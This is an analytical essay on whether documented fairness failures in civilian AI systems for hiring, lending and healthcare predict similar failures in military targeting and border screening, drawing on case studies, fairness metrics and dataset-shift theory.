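# Whether fairness failures in civilian AI predict failures in military, border and other coercive uses

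## What it would mean for one failure to predict another

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applicants, lenders use it to score borrowers, and hospitals use it to choose which patients get extra care. Researchers have documented that some of these systems make more mistakes about one group than another, or pass over one group more often. Armed forces, border agencies and immigration police use software built on similar methods, where a mistake can lead to a strike, a detention or a refusal of entry. Many people who write about military AI reason that because systems in hiring, credit and medicine have treated groups unequally, systems that pick targets or screen travellers will do the same.

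Civilian settings are uses such as hiring, credit and medicine, where errors deprive people of jobs, money or care. Coercive settings are uses where the output can lead to force, detention, deportation or refusal of entry, with lethal uses as the extreme case. A finding from one setting transfers if it also holds in another.

The clearest statement of the inference comes from Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Bode gives two reasons for it. Civilian technology companies increasingly work with armed forces, and both sides use the same techniques, such as machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data. A 2018 primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, had already gone from loans, hiring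 and the release of prisoners to autonomous weapons, whose algorithms it described as "not qualitatively different" from others. Governments argue this way too. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, quote a paper that Austria, Canada, Mexico and six other states submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons: "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". A post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, PRIO's *Artificial Intelligence, Warfare, and Bias*, draws its lessons for targeting from face recognition and from risk scores in US courts. (Those scores are non-military, but they can help to keep a person in prison, which makes them coercive in the sense above.)

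The UNIDIR primer also contains a reason to doubt this argument. It lists "transfer context bias" as a source of failure: a system that works in its intended setting can go wrong elsewhere, as a self-driving car designed for American roads would in Britain. If moving a system changes its behaviour, measurements from the old setting are an unreliable guide to the new one. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), writing about fairness research in general, list a "Portability Trap" among five errors that come from ignoring how social context and technology interact.

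### Cause, group and size

A forecast about coercive systems can mean at least three things, and the writers above do not say which they have in mind.

The weakest claim is that both failures will have the same cause. Colleges and coding firms select people by test scores, and UNIDIR points out that applicants from poor families often score lower because they lack tutoring, not ability. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a hypothetical military case in which software uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are near a target, and so overlooks people with little access to phones. In both cases the developer has picked a convenient stand-in for the thing that matters (a proxy label, if the model's task is to predict the stand-in), and it fits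 some people worse than others. The cause is the same even if the people harmed are teenagers in one case and elderly villagers in the other.

The claim that the same groups will suffer is bolder. For skin colour it is at least plausible. Commercial face-analysis products have done worst on dark-skinned women, and SIPRI worries that the disproportionate number of online pictures of dark-skinned terrorists could make a military system more likely to identify Black people as threats. For sex, the pattern may well reverse. Hiring software is usually feared to favour men, so a forecast based on it would be wrong if targeting systems put men at greater risk. In SIPRI's example, a system mistakes men who are hunting, or firing guns at a celebration, for fighters because its training data described the enemy as groups of young men with weapons. PRIO cites the researcher Sarah Shoker, who argued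 that the Bush and Obama administrations had a lower threshold for killing men with drones than for killing women.

The boldest claim is that the gap will be of similar size. Bode cites the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis products and found that the worst failed on dark-skinned women about a third of the time. Someone who expects a border camera to fail on dark-skinned women at the same rate is making this claim.

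Bode's two reasons, shared suppliers and shared techniques, support the claim about causes. They make it likely that the same faults will turn up, but they don't establish who would be harmed or how much. Bode adds that military training data may be narrower, perhaps from a single conflict, and that this may make bias worse. This is a claim about the size of the bias, but Bode doesn't give a number.

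Social scientists study questions like these as problems of external validity. In Campbell and Stanley's classic 1963 definition, quoted in *External Validity* (2015), external validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalizes to. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, distinguish two kinds. Let τ(θ) be the true effect in setting θ, with the measurement and the comparison held fixed. An effect has exact external validity from θ₁ to θ₂ if τ(θ₁) = τ(θ₂), and sign-congruent external validity if the two share a sign. Exact validity implies sign-congruence, but not the reverse. Their formulas concern treatment effects, but the logic also fits a subgroup gap, the difference in an error rate or outcome between two groups. If the gap keeps its size and sign, the same group must fare worse in both settings.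 Harm to the same group does not imply the same cause, because two systems can hurt the same people for unrelated reasons. Predicting who will be harmed is therefore "bolder" than predicting the type of fault only in the sense that the forecast can be wrong in more ways.

### Counting the errors

A gap between groups has to be measured in some unit. In a made-up example, a border agency screens 1,000 travellers from group A and 1,000 from group B for forged passports, and someone later establishes whether each passport was forged.

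| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Forged passport, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Forged passport, not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Genuine passport, flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Genuine passport, not flagged | 810 | 720 |
| All travellers | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait the system looks for, here 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, here 90 of 900 and 80 of 800, or 10% in each group. The miss rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system fails to flag, here 20 of 100 and 40 of 200, or 20% in each group. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 80 of 170 in group A, or 47%, and 160 of 240 in group B, or 67%.

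Whether this system is fair depends on the criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal miss rates across groups. The system passes. Demographic parity requires equal shares flagged, and there it fails, with 17% against 24%. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. If the base rate is p, the share of people flagged is

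p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

When two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, this sum is equal for both only if the system flags forgers and honest travellers equally often, which makes the system useless. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) says the motive for equalized odds is that, unlike parity, it allows a perfectly accurate system when base rates differ. A perfect system here would flag 100 people in group A and 200 in group B.

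The gap in this table is zero, seven or twenty points, depending on the measure. Group B fares worse when the measure is how many people officers stop, but group A fares worse when it is how often a stop is justified.

The kind of error that causes harm also depends on the system's task. A false positive puts a civilian at risk when a system is used to identify fighters, but the dangerous error is a miss when it is used to detect civilians near a target. SIPRI gives the example of a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training images contained none. SIPRI drew its examples from the literature, five interviews and a workshop on hypothetical cases, so they illustrate how harm could arise but not how often it does.

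### What would support or refute each claim

To support the claim about causes, someone has to inspect a coercive system and find the fault there. A stronger test is to repair the suspected part and check whether the gap shrinks. If the gap remains after the repair, or the system never had the part, the claim fails for that system. A gap proves little by itself. UNIDIR imagines a warehouse that hires people based on their ability to lift 40 kilograms. It may hire more men than women, but if the job really requires the lifting, the algorithm has used only relevant information.

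Testing the claim about groups requires error rates by group in both civilian and coercive uses, and a clear reversal between the two would refute it. The same groups must first exist in both settings. American studies of lending compare Black and white applicants, but in a foreign war the division that matters may be religion or dialect, in which case the groups in the civilian finding have no counterpart.

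Predicting the size of a failure has the strictest requirements. Slough and Tyson show that two studies can inform us about external validity only if they make the same comparison and measure things in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between their results may come from how the studies were done rather than from a real difference between the settings, and adding more mismatched studies makes the problem worse. The products tested in Gender Shades had to classify the gender of a face, while a passport gate has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The gate's error rate, whether high or low, would therefore neither confirm nor refute a one-third failure rate in gender classification.

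*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that more civilian studies would help. Its main example uses trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The analysis uses nine terms to describe how the lending environments differ in interest rates, loan sizes and promotion. Six countries yield at most five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of those terms stay undetermined however many households each trial enrols.

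A simpler example of theirs can be adapted to subgroup gaps. Suppose settings differ in two features, speed and secrecy, whose effects on the gap add together. One study covers a slow, open setting and another covers a fast, secret one, where the gap is 12 points larger. We can't work out the gap in a fast, open setting from these two studies, because any split of the 12 points between speed and secrecy fits them equally well. If we assume that neither feature alone can move the gap by more than 10 points, speed accounts for between 2 and 10 points. The assumption narrows the answer without any new data. A hundred more studies of slow, open lenders would not narrow it further.

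### How coercive settings differ

Statisticians use the term dataset shift for any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. War causes many such differences. SIPRI cites figures showing that people with disabilities make up around 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during conflict, so software that relies on pre-war data would underestimate how many people with disabilities live near a target.

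Coercive settings differ from civilian ones in several other ways, most of them matters of degree. The people the system looks for are usually rare, which affects how likely a flag is to be correct and leaves few examples to learn from. SIPRI notes that datasets often have too few examples of people surrendering, and UNIDIR notes that a weapon's classifier trained on too few samples may have to rely on assumed base rates.

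Many of those people also hide or deceive. An ICRC blog post says that many combatants in modern conflicts wear no uniform and move among civilians. Some borrowers mislead lenders too, but a lender can ask for payslips. UNIDIR doubts that a battlefield, where the other side adapts, offers any stable context for collecting training data.

Ground truth can also be missing. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but after a strike, whether the dead were fighters may remain unknown. The lender's record is incomplete too because, as UNIDIR observes, applicants who never got a loan never had the chance to repay it.

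Secrecy makes all of this harder to check, because armed forces classify their data and companies, including civilian developers, mostly keep theirs private. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not tell how many states take that position.

Speed matters most obviously for decision support systems, which recommend or rank options, such as targets, for a person who decides. SIPRI warns that these systems can produce so many recommendations so quickly that checking them becomes a formality. Military users also differ from civilian ones, perhaps for the better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on a hypothetical target-identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appeared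 to make appropriate use of the AI more likely, although the experiment could not prove that training was the reason.

Harm in coercive settings is often irreversible. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can kill them within moments, whereas a bank that refuses a loan can grant it a year later. Medicine is the civilian exception, because a patient who misses treatment may die.

The last difference is whether people can appeal, though civilian systems don't always allow it either. UNIDIR notes that banks often discourage or prohibit staff from overruling the algorithm, and that a rejected applicant may have no way to appeal. In coercive uses, a person killed by mistake cannot appeal, and a traveller turned back at a border may have to do so from another country.

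## The record in hiring, credit and medicine

Civilian systems have gone wrong for at least five reasons. A model can predict the wrong quantity, copy biased decisions, have less information about some people than others, rely on faulty measurements, or be used in a setting unlike the one where it was developed. Each fault arises under a condition that an evaluator could also look for in a border or targeting system. Researchers understand some of these faults much better than others, mainly because companies rarely let outsiders see a system's inputs, outputs and later outcomes together.

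### Predicting the wrong thing

The best evidence concerns software that many American hospitals use to decide who gets extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration, and doctors got a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

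At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's costs in the following year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the paper proposes other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and doctors' own attitudes. Whatever the causes, even a perfectly accurate forecast of cost would understate how ill Black patients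 are.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
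| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

By the usual measures of accuracy all three look respectable, yet the Black share nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. (People often quote a larger jump from this paper, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. It describes an ideal ranking, not a model that anyone trained.)

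Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each score level. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health with cost. With that target, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower by their measure.

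Few claims about the cause of an algorithm's bias have passed a repair test like this. The manufacturer's check also shows that a finding from one hospital held nationwide, though for the same product and the same target.

This bias arises when a proxy label runs lower or higher for one group among people who are equal in what the label is meant to measure. To detect it, a tester needs a second, more direct measure, such as the laboratory results here. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that policing software has the same weakness, since it predicts recorded crime, and police record more crime where they look harder. Black patients got scores that were too low and missed out on care, whereas people in a heavily policed area get scores that are too high and attract still more police.

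### Copying past decisions

The most famous hiring case rests on much weaker evidence. Reuters reported in 2018, citing people who had worked on the project, that Amazon engineers had built software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The model marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers neutralized those terms but could not be sure the model would not discriminate through others, and Amazon abandoned the project. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

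Nobody outside Amazon knows how far apart the scores of men and women were, or exactly why. Recruiters may have favoured men and the model imitated them, or the data may have contained too few successful women for the model to learn what a strong woman's résumé looks like. These explanations need different fixes, and the public account doesn't show which one applies.

In a field experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with equivalent résumés and African American-sounding names. A model trained to reproduce those employers' decisions would learn the same preference.

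The condition to look for is a training set of decisions by people who held one group to a higher standard. An ordinary accuracy test will miss the problem because it marks the model right whenever it agrees with those people. Deleting the protected trait is not enough if other details reveal it, as the word "women's" did. Data on an outcome the deciders didn't control, such as later job performance, would help, but employers have it only for the people they hired.

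### Thin records

Credit scores can disadvantage people even when the scoring formula is sound. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used US scores are noisier indicators of default for historically under-served groups. Most of the noise came from the credit reports themselves, which contain less information about these borrowers, and little came from the way the model fitted the data or from the ban on using race. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), in its account of the work, explains that someone with one credit card and no mortgage has so little credit history that a single missed payment from years ago can have a disproportionate effect on their score.

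Blattner and Nelson then used an economic model of the mortgage market to estimate that equally precise scores would cut disparities in approval rates by about half. Because this estimate describes a hypothetical market, it is weaker evidence than the hospital repair, where the researchers built the new model and measured the result.

Noise can hurt people in two opposite ways, and a hypothetical lender illustrates one of them. Two groups of applicants have the same average creditworthiness, 50, and the same spread, but one group has thick credit files and the other has thin ones, which make its scores noisier. To allow for noise, the lender moves each score toward the average, keeping 80% of the distance from it for thick files and 50% for thin ones. Two applicants who both score 70 then get estimates of 66 and 60. If the cut-off is 62, the lender rejects the applicant with the thin file.

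Suppose the same scale measures how dangerous a traveller is, and the screener uses uncorrected scores. True danger has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 5 for thick files and 10 for thin ones (the figures that justify the lender's 80% and 50%). If officers stop everyone who scores above 80, they stop about 4 in 1,000 people with thick files and 17 in 1,000 with thin ones, although the groups are equally dangerous. With the lender's correction, they would stop fewer people with thin files than with thick ones.

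The condition is that the records are less informative about the trait for one group than for another. Testers can detect this by checking how well scores predict outcomes within each group. A better algorithm can't supply the missing information. Knowing that a group's records are less informative isn't enough to predict whether a screening system will stop its members too often or too rarely, because that also depends on the cut-off and on how the system handles uncertainty.

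### Faulty instruments

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip, and skin pigment absorbs some of that light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples drawn from an artery within ten minutes. It counted how often the true oxygen level was below 88% when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, a range that would reassure most doctors. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The error was more common for Black patients in both datasets, but the gap was about 8 percentage points in the first and about 11 in the second, even though both came from American hospitals using the same kind of device.

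Software that uses the oximeter's readings will carry the same error, even though the oximeter is not an AI system. Unlike the noise in credit files, the mistakes tend to go in one direction, so more readings from the same device will not average them out. If developers train and test a model on these readings, the model will look fair despite the error.

Here the condition is an instrument whose error depends on a physical trait that is more common in one group. Finding the error requires a better instrument and a sample of people measured with both. Skin absorbs light the same way everywhere, so this fault would follow the same people from the clinic to the border if the border used oximeters. Cameras also have trouble with dark skin, but because of exposure, training pictures and software, so the size of the oximeter's error doesn't predict the size of theirs.

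### Leaving home

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to hospitals, also sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Part of the drop in AUC may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and when they counted a prediction as made.

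That failure affects patients in general. A subgroup gap arises only if the move hurts one group more than another. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, offer a possible example. They trained a diabetes model on 15,685 people from a US survey with physical examinations and tested it on almost 1.3 million people from a telephone survey. The AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717. In the telephone survey, it was 0.742 for adults under 40 and 0.607 for those aged 60 and over.

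Pall and colleagues give no results by age for the original survey, so it is unclear whether the move caused the age gap or the gap was already there. The surveys also measured things differently, with 25% of people counted as physically active in one and 76% in the other. Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. For example, it reports no significant difference between men and women, although their confidence intervals do not overlap. The figures are best treated as rough.

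A civilian product used at a border or in a war will nearly always face dataset shift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome or in how people record them. From this we can predict that performance will change, but not whose errors will grow.

### Hiring tools in court

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over data that could show which of these faults a hiring tool has, but *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched American case, has not got that far in almost four years. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its tools. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces, which would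 mean the software copies past decisions. Workday disputes the allegation.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue as one of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this step has a "low bar". Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. One of these is that the software can screen out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools look only at qualifications.

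More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to deny the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability. The judge will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools are biased.

The filings do show how hard it is to identify a cause. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it. Workday also says that applicants described the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on the disputed features as from 112 that had. If so, something other than those features may explain many of the rejections. But these are a defendant's arguments,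 and similar experiences do not establish that rejection rates were similar.

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can test language models more directly by giving them résumés. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine models about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. They counted a candidate as selected if the model scored them at or above its median score, then divided the selection rate of the worst-off racial group by that of the best-off. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Eight of the nine models fell below 0.8, and the ratios for all nine ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian, 69% of White, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American candidates, but 68% of both men and women.

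Everyone who wrote this paper works for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, and Eightfold's own model scored best, at 0.96. Since the models saw no names, the differences came from the content of the résumés, and a ratio of selection rates doesn't measure how much of that content was relevant to the job. The accuracy score doesn't resolve this, because it is higher when a model picks the people whom employers had interviewed or hired, so a biased employer would make a biased model look accurate.

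Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, held the qualifications fixed instead. They built pairs of applicant profiles for 76 occupations, changed one profile's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, and asked ten models whom to call for interview. They tested both the base version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, and the finished version, which post-training has taught to follow instructions.

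The finished models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. By contrast, Amazon's tool had favoured men, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found that human employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names. The most consistent bias was against older applicants, whom every finished model penalized by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training increased this penalty by 3.6 points on average.

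The two tests' results on race are compatible. A model can favour a Black-sounding name when qualifications are equal and still select fewer Black candidates from a set of real résumés without names. But even within hiring, the group that fares worse changes with the tool and the test, so knowing that "AI hiring tools are biased" is little help in identifying whom they disadvantage.

### Rejected everywhere

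Bone and colleagues also asked what happens to an applicant when many employers use similar models. They called an applicant systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival in more than half of the trials. If the models had decided by tossing coins, about 1% of applicants would have been systemically excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the finished ones.

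Most of the added agreement was in preferences unrelated to race, sex or age. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' demographic biases by 0.09 and the correlation between their other preferences by 0.38. The most likely reason is that the finished models judge qualifications better and so tend to prefer the same people. But shared bias does explain why some groups are excluded more often than others. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and the rate for combinations of race, sex and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

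The profiles were simplified, and real employers use different instructions, cut-offs and amounts of human review. Still, separate organizations elsewhere also rely on models that share training data or methods. This sharing determines whether someone misjudged by one system can expect a different answer from the next, so it is a separate issue from the five reasons a model might go wrong. An applicant can try another employer, and a traveller another country, but that is little help if those employers or countries all use similar software.

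### How common such failures are

None of the case studies gives a failure rate, because nobody chose the cases at random. Researchers look where they suspect a problem, and journals and newspapers are more likely to publish a finding of bias than a finding of equal treatment. The cases with the largest gaps also become the best known, so an average of the well-known cases would probably exaggerate the typical gap.

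Other failures never come to light. Experts told Reuters that there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know that it has screened them. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published cases suggest. In health care, at least, the practice behind the hospital failure, predicting cost, was common. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The evaluation shows how the industry thought about the problem, but not how large the racial gap was in products that nobody examined for bias.

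To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to choose systems by a rule that does not depend on the results, then report the results for all of them. Bone and colleagues come close. For each major provider, they tested the largest recent open model that would fit on one graphics chip, and all ten models penalized older applicants. This count has a real denominator, but it covers models choosing between two invented people, not the products employers have bought.

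## What mathematics says about fairness after the data change

The sepsis and diabetes models lost accuracy when they moved to new settings, and nobody could have told from the move alone which groups would see more errors. For some kinds of move, this can be worked out mathematically in advance. The theorems apply to one trained model used in two settings, such as a document checker that a bank uses first and a border agency uses later. They don't cover the looser inference from a hiring tool to a targeting system that someone else built, where the inputs, the trait being predicted and the software all differ.

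### Three ways for data to change

X is the input, such as an image or a travel record; Y is whether the person actually has the trait the system is meant to detect; and G is the person's group. "P(Y given X, G)" means the probability of Y among people in group G with input X.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X given G), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X, G) | A camera system that worked mostly by day now works mostly at night |
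| Label shift | P(Y given G), the base rate | P(X given Y, G) | More travellers carry forged passports, but the forgeries look as they did before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X, G), what an input means | Sometimes the mix of inputs | A man with a rifle is a fighter in one place and a hunter or wedding guest in another |

Label shift suits problems where the trait produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms or forgery leaves marks on a passport. For concept shift, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from data. The change happens outside the training data, and no method can withstand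 arbitrary changes in what the inputs mean.

### Why error rates can survive

Suppose that only the base rates change and the model stays as it was. For someone in group g whose true answer is y, the chance of a flag is

P(flag given y, g) = Σ over all x of P(flag given x, g) × P(x given y, g).

The first factor in the sum is the model, which has not changed. The second is the distribution of inputs within each class and group, which by definition stays the same under label shift. The sum therefore has the same value in both settings. It equals the false positive rate for people without the trait and one minus the miss rate for people with it, so both error rates stay the same in every group. If the model satisfied equalized odds before the change, it still does.

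Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that error rates carry over even when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. This applies to unfair models too. If a checker misses 5 points more forgeries in one group than in another, it will still miss 5 points more in that group after the number of forgers has doubled. This is the one case in which mathematics fully supports the strongest forecast, that a gap will keep its size. If the new user picks a different cut-off, the old data still show what the gap will be, because the error rates at every cut-off carry over.

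Demographic parity and positive predictive value can change when the base rate changes, even if error rates stay the same. In the invented passport example, the system had a 10% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate in both groups. In the table, those rates stay fixed and only the share of passports that are forged changes.

| Base rate, A and B | Share flagged, A and B | Parity gap | Positive predictive value, A and B |
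|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 17% and 24% | 7 points | 47% and 67% |
| 20% and 20% | 24% and 24% | 0 points | 67% and 67% |
| 10% and 40% | 17% and 38% | 21 points | 47% and 84% |

Asiaee and Aryan also show that a useful classifier can satisfy parity under two sets of base rates only if the two groups' base rates change in one particular ratio. When both groups have the same error rates, as here, both base rates must change by the same number of percentage points. Predictive value varies nonlinearly with the base rate, which matters most when the trait is rare.

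In the simulation, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every level of shift, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. The data were generated to satisfy the assumption, so this result checks the algebra but doesn't show how often the assumption holds in real moves. The paper also tests a repair that estimates the new base rates from unlabelled data and resets each group's cut-off to restore parity. On census records resampled to create a shift, the repair cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. But in the simulation, restoring parity raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. After a shift, an operator who wants to meet both criteria will usually have to give up one of them.

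A model that satisfies equalized odds can stop satisfying it when the inputs change within a class. Suppose software flags every man carrying a rifle, and 2% of civilian men carry one in both the highlands and the lowlands. The false positive rate is then 2% in both regions. When hunting season opens in the highlands, 30% of civilian men there carry rifles. The model hasn't changed, but the gap in false positive rates has grown from zero to 28 percentage points.

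### Day and night

Covariate shift can widen the gap between two groups' error rates even when the relationship between inputs and correct labels stays the same. A detector that looks for people in camera images might miss 5% of everyone by day, but 10% of one group and 30% of another at night. If night images make up 5% of each group's images, the detector misses 5.25% of the first group and 6.25% of the second, a gap of 1 percentage point. In a place where night images make up 80%, the same detector misses 9% and 25%, a gap of 16 points.

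An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, write the overall gap as a weighted average:

gap = share of day images × gap by day + share of night images × gap at night.

A model with equal error rates between groups under every condition therefore keeps them equal whatever the mix of conditions. Equal average error rates don't guarantee this. A detector that misses 10% of one group and 20% of the other by day, and the reverse at night, looks fair on a half-and-half sample but has a 10-point gap when it is used only at night. A civilian test is therefore much more useful to a later user if it lists results for each condition rather than only the total.

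If the original data contained no night images, the formula cannot predict the gap at night, and An and colleagues call the model's performance in such unseen conditions unpredictable.

Real detectors have shown a milder version of the pattern. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars, all now dated. On average, the detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women by day, and 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women at night. They also missed children more often than adults, by 22 percentage points by day and 25 at night. That gap grew about as much as the one between men and women, but it was already large by day. The daytime results would therefore have predicted the age gap at night fairly well, but not the gap between men and women.

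The mix of groups can change as well. Suppose a system selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population grows from none to all, the overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40%, but each group's own rate stays the same as long as the people within each group are like those before them. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a system's unfairness as how much its overall rate can change when only the group mix changes. For demographic parity, the largest possible change equals the ordinary gap between the groups' selection rates, here 40 points. The paper's guarantee holds for every mix of groups, so the user doesn't need to know the new one, but it covers no other kind of change.

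### Putting a limit on the damage

Often nobody knows exactly how the data will change, but someone may be willing to say by how much at most. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, start from such a limit, B, for each group and find the worst gap that any new setting within the limits could produce. In its simplest form their bound is

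new gap ≤ old gap + Σ over groups of L × B,

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap can grow as that group's data move.

For demographic parity between two groups under label shift, B is the largest change in the group's base rate, and L is the system's flag rate among people with the trait minus its flag rate among people without it. In the passport example, L is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for both groups, and the old gap is 7 points. If either base rate may move by up to 10 points, the new gap can reach 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 points, which happens if group A's base rate falls to zero while group B's rises to 30%. If both rise by 10 points, the gap stays at 7, so the bound overstates the change whenever the groups move together. The better a system separates forgers from honest travellers, the larger L is, and the more its parity gap can change.

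Covariate shift needs more information. For each group, someone has to work out how many times more common each kind of input is in the new setting than in the old one. The bound then adds, for each group,

√(β × (1 − β) × the variance of that ratio),

where β is the share of the group that the system flagged in the old setting. Suppose 5% of the travellers in the passport example arrive after dark, and a new timetable raises this to 10%. The formula allows the parity gap to grow by 18 points, although neither group's flag rate could really move by more than 5, since only 5% of travellers have swapped day for night. If the timetable raises night arrivals to 80%, the formula allows an increase of 276 points. A gap can't exceed 100, so by then the bound has stopped limiting anything.

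Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. They trained models to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and compared the results for men and women. They moved some models from one state to another within the same year, and others from 2014 to 2018 within the same state. Neither change exactly matched a standard type of shift, but a statistical test suggested that moves between states mostly changed the inputs and moves through time mostly changed the base rates.

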